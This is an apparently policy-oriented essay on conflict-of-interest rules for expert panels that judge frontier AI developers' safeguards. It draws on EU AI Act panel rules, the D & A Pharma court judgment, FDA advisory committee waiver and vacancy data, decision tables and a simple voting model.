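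Developers have an argument for controlling access themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, says that companies bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A company knows when a test version is close to the final product and which parts of it are most sensitive. Each additional tester also increases the risk of a leak, so the Forum thinks assessors should receive only the information they need.

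Security concerns justify letting a developer object to an assigned evaluator for a specific reason, such as weak protection against hackers, but not letting it choose the evaluator. The assigning body could decide whether the reason was serious enough. The argument about timing is stronger, because an evaluator that arrives too early will test a model nobody will use. But the developer can set the start date for when the model is ready without also limiting the test to four days.

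Money cannot replace access to unreleased models, and only a legal right to that access would address evaluators' dependence on developers for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power", and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. SecureBio's four days with Astra would have satisfied a law that merely required "access". The law should set a minimum number of working days, include a version of the model without its safeguards, provide enough computing for the tests, and protect the evaluator's right to publish unfavourable results. Even the Illinois audit law leaves developers to hire their own auditors.

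Even with a legal right to access, evaluators would have some reason to stay on good terms with developers, because a law can't easily force engineers to be helpful. OpenAI's staff, for example, answered METR's questions during a busy period, and the company let METR run its models at unusually high speed so that it could analyse the data quickly. Evaluators who criticised a company would no longer risk losing access, but they could still lose this extra help.

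The proposals also come from people with an interest in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more auditing work, and the Frontier Model Forum represents the companies that would pay. The Forum still agrees that evaluators need "sustainable funding models", so the disagreement is mainly about who controls the money and the access.

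Until such arrangements exist, a panel can ask every developer that supports a member's laboratory or employer to promise in writing not to reduce that support because of the member's work on the panel. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a company can give another reason for ending a grant. The promise would be more useful if the developer also agreed to tell the panel's officials whenever it ended or reduced support within, say, a year of a panel opinion. Officials could then see whether critics lost their grants and access more often than other members did.

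## Choosing between disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Once officials have judged how serious an expert's tie is, they have to decide what the expert may still do. Some critics of industry influence think nobody with a conflict of interest should sit on a panel. Regulators and medical societies mostly prefer to limit an expert's role according to how serious the tie is, so a professor with a small grant keeps more of her role than an engineer with a large shareholding.

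### The case for excluding everyone with a conflict

In September 2024, about six months before the Commission adopted the EU panel's rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the Commission in a letter to avoid any conflict of interest on the panel. The letter quotes David Michaels, an epidemiologist who ran the US workplace safety agency from 2009 to 2017, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

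Unlike exclusion, managing a conflict requires officials to estimate how far a tie will sway an expert, choose a restriction that offsets that influence, and find out afterwards whether the restriction worked. They rarely have the knowledge to do this. The expert often can't judge her own bias, and the disclosure experiments found that people who learn of an adviser's bias tend to correct for it badly.

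Officials also have a reason to be lenient, because they need well-known experts and want the work to go ahead. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined four EU agencies and concluded that none managed conflicts adequately, according to *Conflicts of interest at the EFSA* (2013). The auditors counted EFSA's policies among the most advanced of the four. EFSA has since tightened its rules, so the finding is better evidence of how hard conflicts are to manage than of how well EFSA manages them today.

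A blanket ban can also spare experts' feelings. *Recruitment errors* (2017), a report on EFSA's panels by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, calls a financial conflict a recruitment error by the agency and says it implies no moral judgement on the expert.

Michaels (2021), in *Testimony of Professor David Michaels*, told a committee of the US Congress that disclosure cannot repair the studies companies submit to regulators, because the conflict has already shaped the research by the time anyone reads it. He described consulting firms that produce reports defending their clients' hazardous products. These firms usually disclose who pays them, but the client still gets the conclusion it wanted. Michaels drew his conclusions mainly from company studies. On a panel, his argument applies most directly to a rapporteur, who selects and presents the evidence her colleagues see, and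 is weaker for one voter among sixty.

Even Michaels left some room for judgement. He suggested letting agencies disregard a study they find "irreparably tainted", which requires someone to decide how tainted it is. He also saw value in some basic research by manufacturers.

ICCL expected no shortage of candidates, since the Commission and the member states fund many of the best academics. If the Commission still needed experts with conflicts, ICCL suggested considering them for the advisory forum, a separate body under the AI Act. But in the same letter, ICCL quoted Jonathan Kanter, then a senior US antitrust official, who said it was "increasingly rare" to meet a truly neutral academic expert in many fields. If that is true of AI, a ban would exclude far more people than ICCL expected.

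The Commission's draft rules came close to the strict view. Under them, experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider, and the absence of a conflict was a selection criterion, according to ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). ICCL wanted to add that a candidate who declared any conflict would be ineligible. It also objected to a recital under which officials were to consider "possible conflicts" when assigning tasks, because a panel without conflicts would have none to consider.

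The final regulation instead dropped both phrases and kept possible conflicts as a factor in assigning tasks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, also reported significant changes to the conflict-of-interest provisions.

### The case for matching the response to the tie

The ties that worry critics often come from the same work that made someone an expert. In its policy, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) distinguishes having interests from having competing interests, because interests and experience contribute to a person's expertise. On this view, officials should ask whether a tie could affect the task and restrict the expert only as far as necessary.

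Stricter rules reduce the expertise available to panels. When the European Medicines Agency (EMA) proposed to tighten its policy, BioMed Alliance (2024), which speaks for medical societies, warned that the changes might reduce the supply of highly qualified experts and the quality of their advice. EMA partly agreed in its *Outcome of Public consultation on Policy 0044* (2025). It expected little effect on its main committees, whose rapporteurs are mostly long-serving employees of national regulators. But it thought specialist advisory groups would be harder to fill, and that it might have to look beyond researchers who run drug trials to doctors who treat patients with the condition.

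Few governments have had time to build up a large staff of experts on advanced models, so AI panels have less in-house expertise to draw on. The nearest equivalent to EMA's plan would be to replace people who built a safeguard with people who have attacked or studied it from outside. The outsiders may be better at finding its weaknesses but less able to say whether a fix is feasible.

A panel can also reach a bad verdict because nobody on it understands the system. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) surveyed FDA advisers and found that many were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by those with minor conflicts. The advisers had a stake in this answer, because the FDA had already let them serve and some presumably had minor conflicts themselves.

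Supporters of graded rules also say that people can take a declared tie into account. It is doubtful that colleagues can discount what a conflicted member tells them. Officials are more likely to be able to account for the tie, because they can change her role before she says anything.

A total ban could also make declarations less honest. If a single $500 fee disqualifies an applicant, she has a strong reason not to declare it, and officials who want her on the panel have a reason to decide that the fee is not a conflict.

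### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides agree about the closest financial ties. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Food Safety Authority both use graded rules, but they still exclude anyone who currently works for or owns shares in a company their work affects. The two sides also largely agree that experts should not be excluded for their opinions. Corporate Europe Observatory would manage intellectual conflicts through diverse membership and transparency, and a document published by Democrats on the US House Science Committee recommends eliminating financial conflicts and balancing points of view. The EMA refused to exclude experts for views they had expressed, partly because doing so would not respect freedom of speech.

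Drafters disagree mainly about former employees, laboratories with grants or credits, and evaluators who need access to models. The choice depends partly on whether a panel can find equally able people without such ties, and partly on how far one trusts officials to grade ties honestly when they are short of experts. Strict drafters would rather lose some good members every year than rely on officials' honesty, while lenient drafters think a published table and written reasons will keep officials honest enough.

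The choice between the strict and graded views should depend partly on the panel's task. The strict view is more convincing for verdicts on a named developer, because outsiders can rarely check them. The graded view is more convincing for general standards, since outsiders can usually read these in draft.

### What each response leaves in place

The responses below run roughly from mildest to strictest. Officials can combine them, and public disclosure should normally accompany all the others.

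| Response | What it prevents | What it leaves | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure | Officials assigning work without knowing about a tie | The expert's full influence, and no outside check on officials | Officials have a file full of ties and have restricted nobody |
| Public disclosure | Secret ties, and some new ones that experts can avoid | The expert's full influence on her colleagues | Readers learn of a tie only after the opinion appears |
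| Non-voting witness | A conflicted vote or draft | Her control over facts that only she knows | The opinion repeats her account without another source |
| Recusal from drafting or voting | A conflicted draft or vote on one item | Her influence on the agenda and on colleagues | The draft's history contains her comments, or she stays in the room |
| Waiver with published reasons | Secret exceptions, and the loss of irreplaceable knowledge | The whole conflict, apart from what any conditions cover | Officials grant nearly every request or reuse the same reasons |
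| Divestment | Further gains from the share price | Friendships, reputation and hopes of a job | She buys the shares back, or passes them to a relative |
| Exclusion | Any direct part in the panel's work | Gaps in the panel's knowledge | The developer finds basic technical errors in the opinion |

Panels differ in whether they let witnesses join the discussion. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses what causes cancer, invites a limited number of specialists with conflicts of interest when it needs their knowledge. They can join the discussions, but they can't draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data or take part in the evaluations, according to UCSF (2025), which recommends a similar approach for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Expert witnesses at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) answer questions but do not join the discussion. EMA's approach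 is better suited to a verdict on one developer, because a persuasive specialist who joins the discussion can influence the verdict nearly as much as a voting member. In either case, the panel should check what the witness says against documents or a second witness with different interests.

A member who is recused only from the vote can still argue for her preferred result. Recusal from the discussion as well is stronger, but she can still talk to colleagues between meetings, and they may hesitate to criticise her old team because she will be back for the next item. Officials can track how often members recuse themselves. On the FDA's drug committees, members often declared conflicts but very rarely recused themselves.

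Recusal works badly when the EU panel votes on alerts, because a member's absence has the same effect as a vote against. A member who owns shares in the developer under review would protect them by recusing herself. The regulation provides for a replacement when the Commission dismisses a member, but not when a member sits out one task. Exclusion may be better than repeated recusal for someone who would have to sit out many alerts, because her seat would go to a person who can vote.

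A restriction is only as strict as the conditions for waiving it. The FDA has typically granted waivers because the conflict was insignificant or because the expert was too valuable to lose, according to The Scientist's *Conflicts of interest at Federal agencies*. The published reasons for a waiver should make clear which of these applies. If officials keep granting waivers for trivial ties, they should raise the threshold at which a tie triggers a restriction. If they say nobody else has the expertise, they should describe their search so that outsiders can suggest someone they missed.

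Divestment ends a financial interest but not the relationship that produced it. The European Medicines Agency lifts its restriction once an expert has sold her shares, and says that a further waiting period would be disproportionate. One respondent to its consultation wanted a waiting period for every kind of interest. As a compromise, drafters could ban experts from buying the shares back during their term and for a year afterwards, which would be little burden to an honest seller.

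### The D&A Pharma judgment

EU law limits how lenient a panel's rules can be. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). In 2018 the French company D & A Pharma applied for permission to sell Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee on human medicines gave an unfavourable opinion in October 2019, and the company asked for a re-examination. The committee consulted a group of outside experts and gave a second unfavourable opinion in April 2020. The Commission refused the application that July.

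The company objected to two of the outside experts. One was the principal investigator of a European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence, and the other was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. A lower court, the General Court, rejected the complaint in 2022. It found that the two drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for people who wanted to stop. Its other reasons were that the experts had given their opinion as a group, that neither of the two had led it, and that the company had no evidence of biased statements.

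The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024. It said that impartiality has a subjective side, which concerns a person's actual bias, and an objective side. On the objective side, an EU body must offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias". The test comes from the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Several consequences follow for a panel:

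- A company does not have to show that an expert said or did anything biased. It usually couldn't, because the deliberations are confidential.
- A collective opinion does not cure the problem, because a conflicted member may have influenced the others.
- The member does not have to be the chair or rapporteur.
- Keeping her out of the final deliberations and vote is not always enough. An investigator on a company-sponsored trial may not even join the discussion of a rival drug.

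ICCL cites the judgment, but the Court did not adopt ICCL's position. It allows graded rules as long as the restrictions are strong enough. The Court accepted that EMA has broad discretion to balance impartiality against the need for the best scientific advice, and that restrictions should reflect the importance of the interest. But an agency may not impose inadequate restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

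The Court also annulled the Commission's refusal on a separate ground. EMA had promised in its guidelines to consult its standing advisory group on psychiatry when a company asked, but it set up a new group instead. The Court found that the lower court had not properly examined whether AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals, but did not decide that question itself. ICCL's letter cites the case as a successful challenge to a panel that was not impartial, but leaves out EMA's failure to consult the standing group.

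The judgment still had quick effects. Three days before the ruling, EMA's neurology group had given advice on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi. EMA annulled that advice, which delayed the drug's approval, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). EMA also revised its policy so that its restrictions cover discussions as well as final deliberations and votes, and other products for the same condition as well as the product concerned.

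### How a developer could challenge the EU panel

The right to good administration binds all EU bodies, so the same test should apply to the EU's scientific panel for AI. A developer would probably have to challenge the Commission's decision rather than the panel's opinion. In the Hopveus case, the General Court dismissed the claim against EMA but examined EMA's procedure because the Commission had relied on it.

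Suppose the panel issues an alert about a developer's model by 45 votes to 15, and the Commission then designates the model as having systemic risk. The developer discovers that a member who joined the discussion owned shares in its main competitor. The developer would argue that her interest was enough to raise a legitimate doubt. Under the Court's reasoning, it would not have to show that she argued against the model or changed the result.

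The Commission could reply that the AI Office examines every alert itself. In the Hopveus case, the Court stressed that the experts' opinion had a "potentially decisive influence" on the final decision, and an alert may have less influence than that. The Commission could also argue that one member has little influence on a panel of sixty, but the Court's remarks about collective opinions weaken that defence. No EU court appears to have ruled on either argument for the AI panel.

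The safest course after discovering such a tie is to repeat the discussion and vote without the member before the Commission acts. An EU panel can't rely on a wide voting margin as a reason to let an opinion stand, though it may be a good reason on other panels. Minutes that show who left the room, and when, would help the Commission defend the decision.

Lawsuits will probably expose only some conflicts. A developer has good reason to challenge an unfavourable decision influenced by its competitors' shareholders, but no reason to challenge a favourable one influenced by its own. Members of the public would find it much harder to bring that second challenge before the EU courts. Officials who worry mainly about being sued could therefore screen carefully for ties that bias experts against a developer and neglect those that bias experts in its favour, such as the engineer's shares in her former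 employer.

### A decision table

The answers in the table below fall between the strict and lenient positions. "No" means the member takes no part in the discussion, drafting or vote, though the panel may call her as a witness. Members declare every tie publicly, even where the answer is "yes". R marks an answer based on a rule that an organisation already uses, E one based on evidence about how experts vote, and J one based on judgement.

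| Tie | Vote on that developer | Draft or chair on that developer | Vote on a competitor | Vote on a general standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current job at a developer | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Current advisory role with one developer | No (R, E) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Shares or options worth $15,000 or more | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Shares or options worth less | No (J) | No (J) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) |
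| Job that ended within three years | No (R) | No (R) | After one year (J) | Yes (R) |
| Job that ended earlier | Yes, except on her own work (R) | Yes, except on her own work (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) |
| More than 25% of research money in the field from developers | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Smaller grant from one developer | No (E) | No (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) |
| Smaller grants from several developers | Yes (E) | No (R) | Yes (E) | Yes (R) |
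| Spouse with a current job or shares | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) |
| Talks about a job | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (J) |
| Employer tests that developer's unreleased models | No (J) | No (J) | Yes (J) | Yes (J) |

A drafter can cite an existing rule for 37 of the 48 answers, but these rules come mainly from medicine and often contradict each other, so choosing between them also takes judgement. For example, the National Academies would let someone with $10,000 of shares in a company vote on that company, while EMA would not let her join the committee.

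The answers marked E rest on FDA votes, where the bias was clear only among members tied solely to the company under review, and the pattern may not extend to AI grants. But the amount of work members would miss under each restriction supports the same answers. A professor with a single funder can sit out that company's cases and still do most of the panel's work, while one with grants from four developers might have to sit out nearly everything.

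The last row has no direct precedent in medicine. Its rationale is that an evaluator who might lose access to a model has a reason to go easy on its developer. If several members' employers test the same model, applying this rule could remove most of the panel's practical knowledge of it, so the panel should plan to call some of those members as witnesses.

A strict and a lenient drafter would change many of the answers:

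| Tie | Strict drafter | Lenient drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at a developer | Excluded | Excluded |
| Large current shareholding | Excluded until sold, then a waiting period | Recused from matters that affect its value, with waivers for rare expertise |
| Shares worth less than $15,000 | Excluded | Full part, with public disclosure |
| Past job | Excluded for five years | Recused on that developer for one year |
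| Small grants | Excluded | Full part, but not as rapporteur on a funder's product |
| Employer tests unreleased models | Excluded; advises from outside | Full part, unless the model is one she tested herself |

Under the middle version, the engineer with $1.5 million of unsold shares can't sit on the panel until she sells them all. She could then judge competitors and vote on standards immediately, because she left her job two years ago. She would have to wait another year before judging her former employer, and could never judge her own filters. Under the strict version, she would have to wait at least three more years for a seat. The lenient version would let her judge her former employer's newer safeguards as soon as she had sold her shares.

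The 25% row also needs to state how compute credits are valued, because the method can determine whether a professor stays on the panel.

### Who should decide

Somebody has to apply the table and rule on the cases it doesn't cover. Under the European Commission regulation, the EU panel's secretariat identifies and manages conflicts, the Commission assigns tasks after consulting the chair, and the AI Office can dismiss members. EMA's system automatically sorts each declaration into one of three levels of interest, and the agency's secretariat then decides what the expert may do. At EFSA, the legal department coordinates the screening, according to EFSA's *Trusted science*.

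None of these bodies lets a panel's chair decide alone, for good reasons. The EU panel's members recommend their chair by majority vote, so the chair would be ruling on people whose support the chair had needed. The chair also has to get the work finished, so may be reluctant to lose a capable rapporteur. On a divided panel, removing one member can change the outcome, and the chair probably already favours one. The chair may also have ties of their own.

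Still, the chair knows better than most officials what expertise a task requires. Officials should ask the chair's advice on this and make the decision themselves. The vice-chair can advise them when the chair has a tie to the developer concerned.

The AI Office isn't a neutral judge either. It negotiates with developers for information and receives the panel's alerts, so its staff could find a persistent critic inconvenient. A legal officer from outside the teams that deal with developers could apply the table in ordinary cases. Waivers and disputes could go to a committee of an official, an outside lawyer and a panel member without ties to the developer. The committee would hear the expert and publish brief reasons. It should rule before the panel discusses the substance, so that nobody can choose members according to how the discussion is going.

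A committee may take too long when an alert is urgent. EMA can take provisional measures while it investigates a possible conflict, and an AI panel could likewise ask a member to step aside for a few days. But developers could abuse such a rule by filing complaints against critics just before a vote. A complaint should therefore lead to temporary removal only if it identifies a specific tie and includes some evidence of it.

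## Filling a panel when most qualified experts have ties

Strict conflict-of-interest rules may leave officials with too few candidates to fill a panel. For an AI panel, the risk depends on how many people are qualified to judge a developer's safeguards but have never worked for or relied on developers. Experts disagree about how many there are.

### Are independent experts scarce?

Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, thinks experts without ties to AI companies are hard to find. He told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means "their careers have crossed" with those of people at the companies. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, pointed out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also do evaluations. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) likewise expected publicly funded academics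 to be enough to fill the EU's panel.

An academic with public funding can judge whether a developer tested its filters properly and whether the results support its claims, but she is less likely to know which weaknesses the developer's engineers worried about and never wrote down. Skilled outsiders are also easier to train than insiders. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), many candidates wanted to work at METR, and it hired researchers from top doctoral programmes. However, those recruits now work for an organisation that needs access from developers.

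Medicine had the same argument earlier. In 2011 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said it was difficult to find highly experienced people without conflicts. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (2011) replied with a survey of 2,914 American academics. Almost half had no relationship with industry, and about a third of those, or roughly one in six of all respondents, were full professors. The group also cited a list of nearly 100 independent medical experts that two journalists had compiled, though it conceded that some were former reporters. These figures show that independent experts exist, but a committee on a rare disease may still not find one who knows the disease.

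### What happened when Congress capped waivers

Congress tightened the rules for the FDA's committees in 2007 and loosened them in 2012, which allows a rough test of both positions. According to an FDA summary, the 2007 law capped the waivers the agency could grant each year at a percentage of the members taking part in meetings. Congress dropped the cap after complaints that empty seats might slow drug approvals, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012).

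| Fiscal year | Cap on waivers | Members with waivers | Vacant seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | In force | Under 5% | 33% |
| 2011 | 12.8% | Under 5% | 23% |
| 2012 | 11.5% | 1% or less | Up to 24% |
| 2013 | None | Under 1% | 14% |
| 2014 | None | 0.26% | 15% |
| 2022 | None | Under 4% | 14% |
| 2024 | None | Under 3% | 28% |

The FDA never came close to the cap, as the Project On Government Oversight pointed out when it argued against loosening the rules. Vacancies did fall around the time of the repeal, from 24% during the 2012 fiscal year (Pink Sheet, *Conflict of Interest Reform*) to a record low of 14% at the end of 2013 (Pink Sheet, *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*). But extra waivers cannot explain the fall, because the agency gave them to no more than 1% of members in any year from 2012 to 2016, according to the American Medical Association's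 *FDA Conflict of Interest* (2019). Vacancies later doubled between 2022 and 2024, when there was no cap.

The cap may still have changed how officials behaved. Two studies linked a fall in waivers after late 2008 to the 2007 law, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits US agencies for Congress. Staff who know that waivers are capped may stop asking for them well before they reach the cap.

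The agency's officials gave different accounts of how conflict-of-interest rules affected its committees. In November 2010, when 177 seats were empty, one official told The Washington Times (2010) that the rules had not caused the vacancies, because staff apply them to each vote separately. Woodcock told Congress the following year that the agency had delayed some meetings because it had to excuse people after reading their financial details. Both could be right, since a committee can have all its seats filled and still lack a qualified member for a particular drug.

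In fiscal year 2024, FDA staff contacted 762 people about 32 advisory committee meetings, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*. Of these, 49 did not attend because of possible conflicts and 264 did not attend for other reasons. In fiscal year 2022, possible conflicts kept 54 people away and other reasons kept away 193, according to *Fiscal Year 2022's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*. These counts leave out anyone who knew the rules and never applied, and the agency has admitted errors in some earlier reports. Even so, conflicts seem to be a small part of the overall recruitment problem.

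Conflicts of interest make panels harder to fill in some specialties than in others. For a May 2024 meeting on genetic tests, staff contacted 31 people and lost eight to possible conflicts. GAO found that the cancer drugs committee needed 24 waivers between June 2018 and September 2024, while nine other drug committees needed none. An AI panel judging one developer's filters will probably be more like the genetics and cancer committees than the average committee.

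Strict limits on ties may also lower a panel's expertise, as well as leave seats empty. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the 2007 law led to a sharp drop in members' average expertise. Members also voted for approval more often, which nobody had intended. Perhaps less expert members find it harder to challenge a company's case. But the study compares two periods, and the drugs under review and the FDA's criteria also changed between them.

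The FDA's later experience also shows that a low waiver rate can hide other exceptions. When a member has no disqualifying financial interest but people might reasonably doubt her impartiality, the agency can grant an *appearance authorisation* instead of a waiver. It granted 123 of these between 2018 and 2024, according to GAO, and does not publish their details. Drafters who cap waivers should therefore count every kind of permission towards the cap.

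The agency also withdrew its 2008 guidance, which included the $50,000 limit, in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether staff still apply that limit. In January 2025 a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms received a waiver, partly because the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

Officials can also avoid a committee's rules by asking another group for advice. In 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, called the agency's advisory committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive" (Zuckerman, 2025, *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*). Twelve experts he had picked recommended removing warnings from hormone therapy drugs, and the government announced the change a few months later. FDA officials told GAO that the law on advisory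 committees does not apply to such panels. The FDA's advisory committees met 38 times in 2024 and 11 times in 2025 up to 6 November, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Rules for an AI panel should therefore cover any group that officials ask the same questions.

Public Citizen (2024) wants the FDA to give voting members waivers only in rare cases. The agency is already fairly close, with 12 waivers in a year. This would be much harder for an AI panel that defined disqualifying ties broadly. In an earlier study of the FDA's committees, the Institute of Medicine found that the agency's definition had become so broad that it covered virtually every member. The agency had to consider waivers at almost every meeting, which made the committees look more compromised than they may have been.

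### Friendships, shared offices and later payments

Some ties are not financial, so a monetary threshold cannot screen for them. METR has disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. According to NPR, it also disclosed that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. METR's policy is to weigh the skills a project needs against the potential for bias.

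Such ties can discourage criticism without anybody asking for a favour. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that she and many other researchers felt unable to share honest criticism of developers beyond a few trusted people. She attributes this mainly to confidentiality agreements and developers' informal power. Someone who judges a filter and eats lunch in the same building as its designers also has a reason to soften her criticism.

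The US rule on impartiality covers some personal ties. According to the American Medical Association, it names people in the member's household, relatives she is close to, the employers of her spouse, parents and dependent children, organisations she worked for in the past year, and organisations in which she actively participates. It does not name friends, although the FDA can consider any close relationship with a party to the matter.

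Officials cannot reasonably ban friendships in such a small field, and they have no way to measure them. They can instead ask members whether a close friend, current co-author or former student works on the safety measure under review, and whether they share a workplace with the developer's staff. Members could give names to officials in confidence, while the public version of the disclosure states only that a personal tie to the developer exists. A member should not take part if a friend's own work is under review. A shared office needs a milder remedy, such as reading confidential documents at a desk elsewhere and keeping a written record of any conversation with the developer's staff about the review.

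A declaration form also can't record money that an expert has not yet received. The American Medical Association describes a 2018 investigation of FDA advisers who had reviewed 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. The investigators found "widespread after-the-fact payments or research support" from drug companies. This is a good reason to extend a one-year bar on later jobs to consulting fees and personal research grants, although it doesn't prove that anyone voted in the hope of payment, since companies often hire leading specialists.

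### Why rules treat money and opinions differently

US law describes advisory committees as a source of "diverse opinions" but bars members with a financial interest in the outcome. Many other rules also exclude people with financial interests while seeking a balance of opinions among the members.

Excluding experts for financial ties rather than opinions has practical advantages. An expert can sell shares or turn down a fee, but she can't simply give up her opinions, which she usually formed by studying the subject. Shareholdings are also easier to measure than views. Officials who could exclude people for holding views that were too strong could abuse that power to settle the verdict in advance. Part of Zuckerman's complaint about the FDA's hand-picked panels is that they lack diversity of opinion.

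Critics say the distinction leads officials to concentrate on the weaker influence. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, a working-paper version of Cooper and Golec's study, reports little significant evidence that FDA advisers voted in their financial interests. Members' expertise and their links to advocacy groups were more strongly associated with their votes, sometimes for approval and sometimes against. The published version does report a consistent but weak link between conflicts and approval votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite link under a broader one. Neither version justifies ignoring shareholdings, because an average across all ties can hide a bias among people tied to a single company.

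Another objection is that balance is hard to achieve. Someone may believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and also that a particular safeguard, such as a filter, works well. If officials choose members with a range of views on the size of the danger, the panel may still be lopsided on whether the filter works. It seems better to choose members who disagree about the safeguard itself, such as one who has argued that filters of this type work and another who has argued that they fail.

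A person's income can also depend on her opinions. A campaigner who earns her living by arguing for a halt to advanced AI might lose her job if she publicly approved a release, although her pay doesn't rise or fall with one verdict as a shareholder's wealth does. The US rule on active participation in an organisation suggests where to draw the line. If her group has filed a complaint about the model under review, it is a party to the dispute and she should not vote. If it has only campaigned on AI in general, she can serve, provided she declares her job and her published positions.

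Officials should ask about donors separately, because a campaign group may receive most of its money from someone who owns a large stake in a developer, which gives its staff an indirect interest in that company. Officials could count such donations as developer money and apply the same 25% ceiling as for research funding. They should also record which developer the donor has a stake in, since a donor with shares in one company may welcome the group's criticism of a rival.

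### Twelve candidates for nine seats

Suppose a government needs nine people to decide whether Company A's filters are good enough for a release, and twelve competent candidates apply. The panel will later judge a rival, Company B, and write a standard for all developers. The graded columns in the table follow the decision table that sets a role for each tie, and the strict column treats a spouse's job like the candidate's own.

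| Candidate | Strict rules | Graded: vote on A | Graded: vote on B or the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer who left A two years ago and has $1.5 million of unsold shares | Excluded | No | No |
| 2. Professor whose laboratory gets 20% of its resources from A, mostly as compute credits | Excluded | No | Yes |
| 3. Evaluator whose employer tests A's unreleased models and lets A review reports before publication | Excluded | No | Yes |
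| 4. Research manager at B | Excluded | No | No |
| 5. Security researcher whose husband works at A | Excluded | No | Yes |
| 6. Statistician with $500,000 in an index fund | Serves | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Campaigner who has written that such filters cannot work | Serves | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Professor with small grants from four developers, including A and B | Excluded | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Publicly funded academic who has written that such filters work well | Serves | Yes | Yes |
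| 10. Retired nuclear safety regulator | Serves | Yes | Yes |
| 11. Government cybersecurity specialist | Serves | Yes | Yes |
| 12. Recent doctoral graduate who breaks filters for research and shares an office building with A's staff | Serves | Yes | Yes |

Several of these answers depend on details. The professor in row 2 would lose her seat even under the graded rules if officials valued her credits at list price, which would raise A's share to 28%. The evaluator's review clause could also keep her off a panel with rules like the EU's. The statistician's expected stake in a verdict is only about $100. The campaigner can vote because her group has made no complaint about A's model. Neither set of rules covers the office building in row 12, so officials would have to add conditions of their own.

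Under the strict rules only six people can serve, so three seats stay empty. None of the six has worked for a developer or tested an unreleased model, though the graduate has broken similar filters. The government could advertise again, reduce the panel to five, or accept the vacancies and call the engineer and the evaluator as witnesses.

Ten people are eligible under the graded rules. Officials can appoint the seven who may vote on A and two of the other three: the professor who receives credits, the evaluator and the security researcher. The security researcher could go on the reserve list, because her knowledge overlaps most with the government specialist's. The engineer could also go on the list, in case she sells her shares.

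For the verdict on A, the graded rules add only one voter, the professor with four grants, but afterwards they allow nine people instead of six to judge B and write the standard. A government that expects its panel to spend most of its time on one company's releases would therefore gain less from graded rules than a government that mainly wants it to write standards.

Officials also need a rapporteur for A. The professor with four grants can't draft, and the campaigner and the academic in row 9 have both taken public positions on the question. The graduate knows the most about breaking filters, but she sees A's staff every day. That leaves the statistician, the retired regulator and the government specialist, none of whom has built or attacked such a filter. The specialist is probably the best choice, with the graduate checking the technical passages.

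Some FDA committees have had one non-voting member who represents industry and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. This arrangement would work badly for AI because there are only a few rivals, and B's research manager would learn confidential details of A's safeguards. She can submit written evidence instead.

### How much tied votes can change

A simple model gives a sense of how much a few tied members matter. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real panel. Nine members vote independently, and approval needs five votes. Each member without ties approves with probability 0.45, and each tied member with probability 0.65. With no tied members, the chance of approval is the sum of the chances of five, six, seven, eight and nine votes in favour:

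P(approval) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9

This comes to 38%. With two tied members, there are three possibilities:

- Both approve (42% of the time), so the panel needs three of the other seven votes. It gets them 68% of the time.
- One approves (46%), so it needs four of the seven, which happens 39% of the time.
- Neither approves (12%), so it needs five of the seven, which happens 15% of the time.

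Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 49%.

| Tied members among the nine | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 65% |

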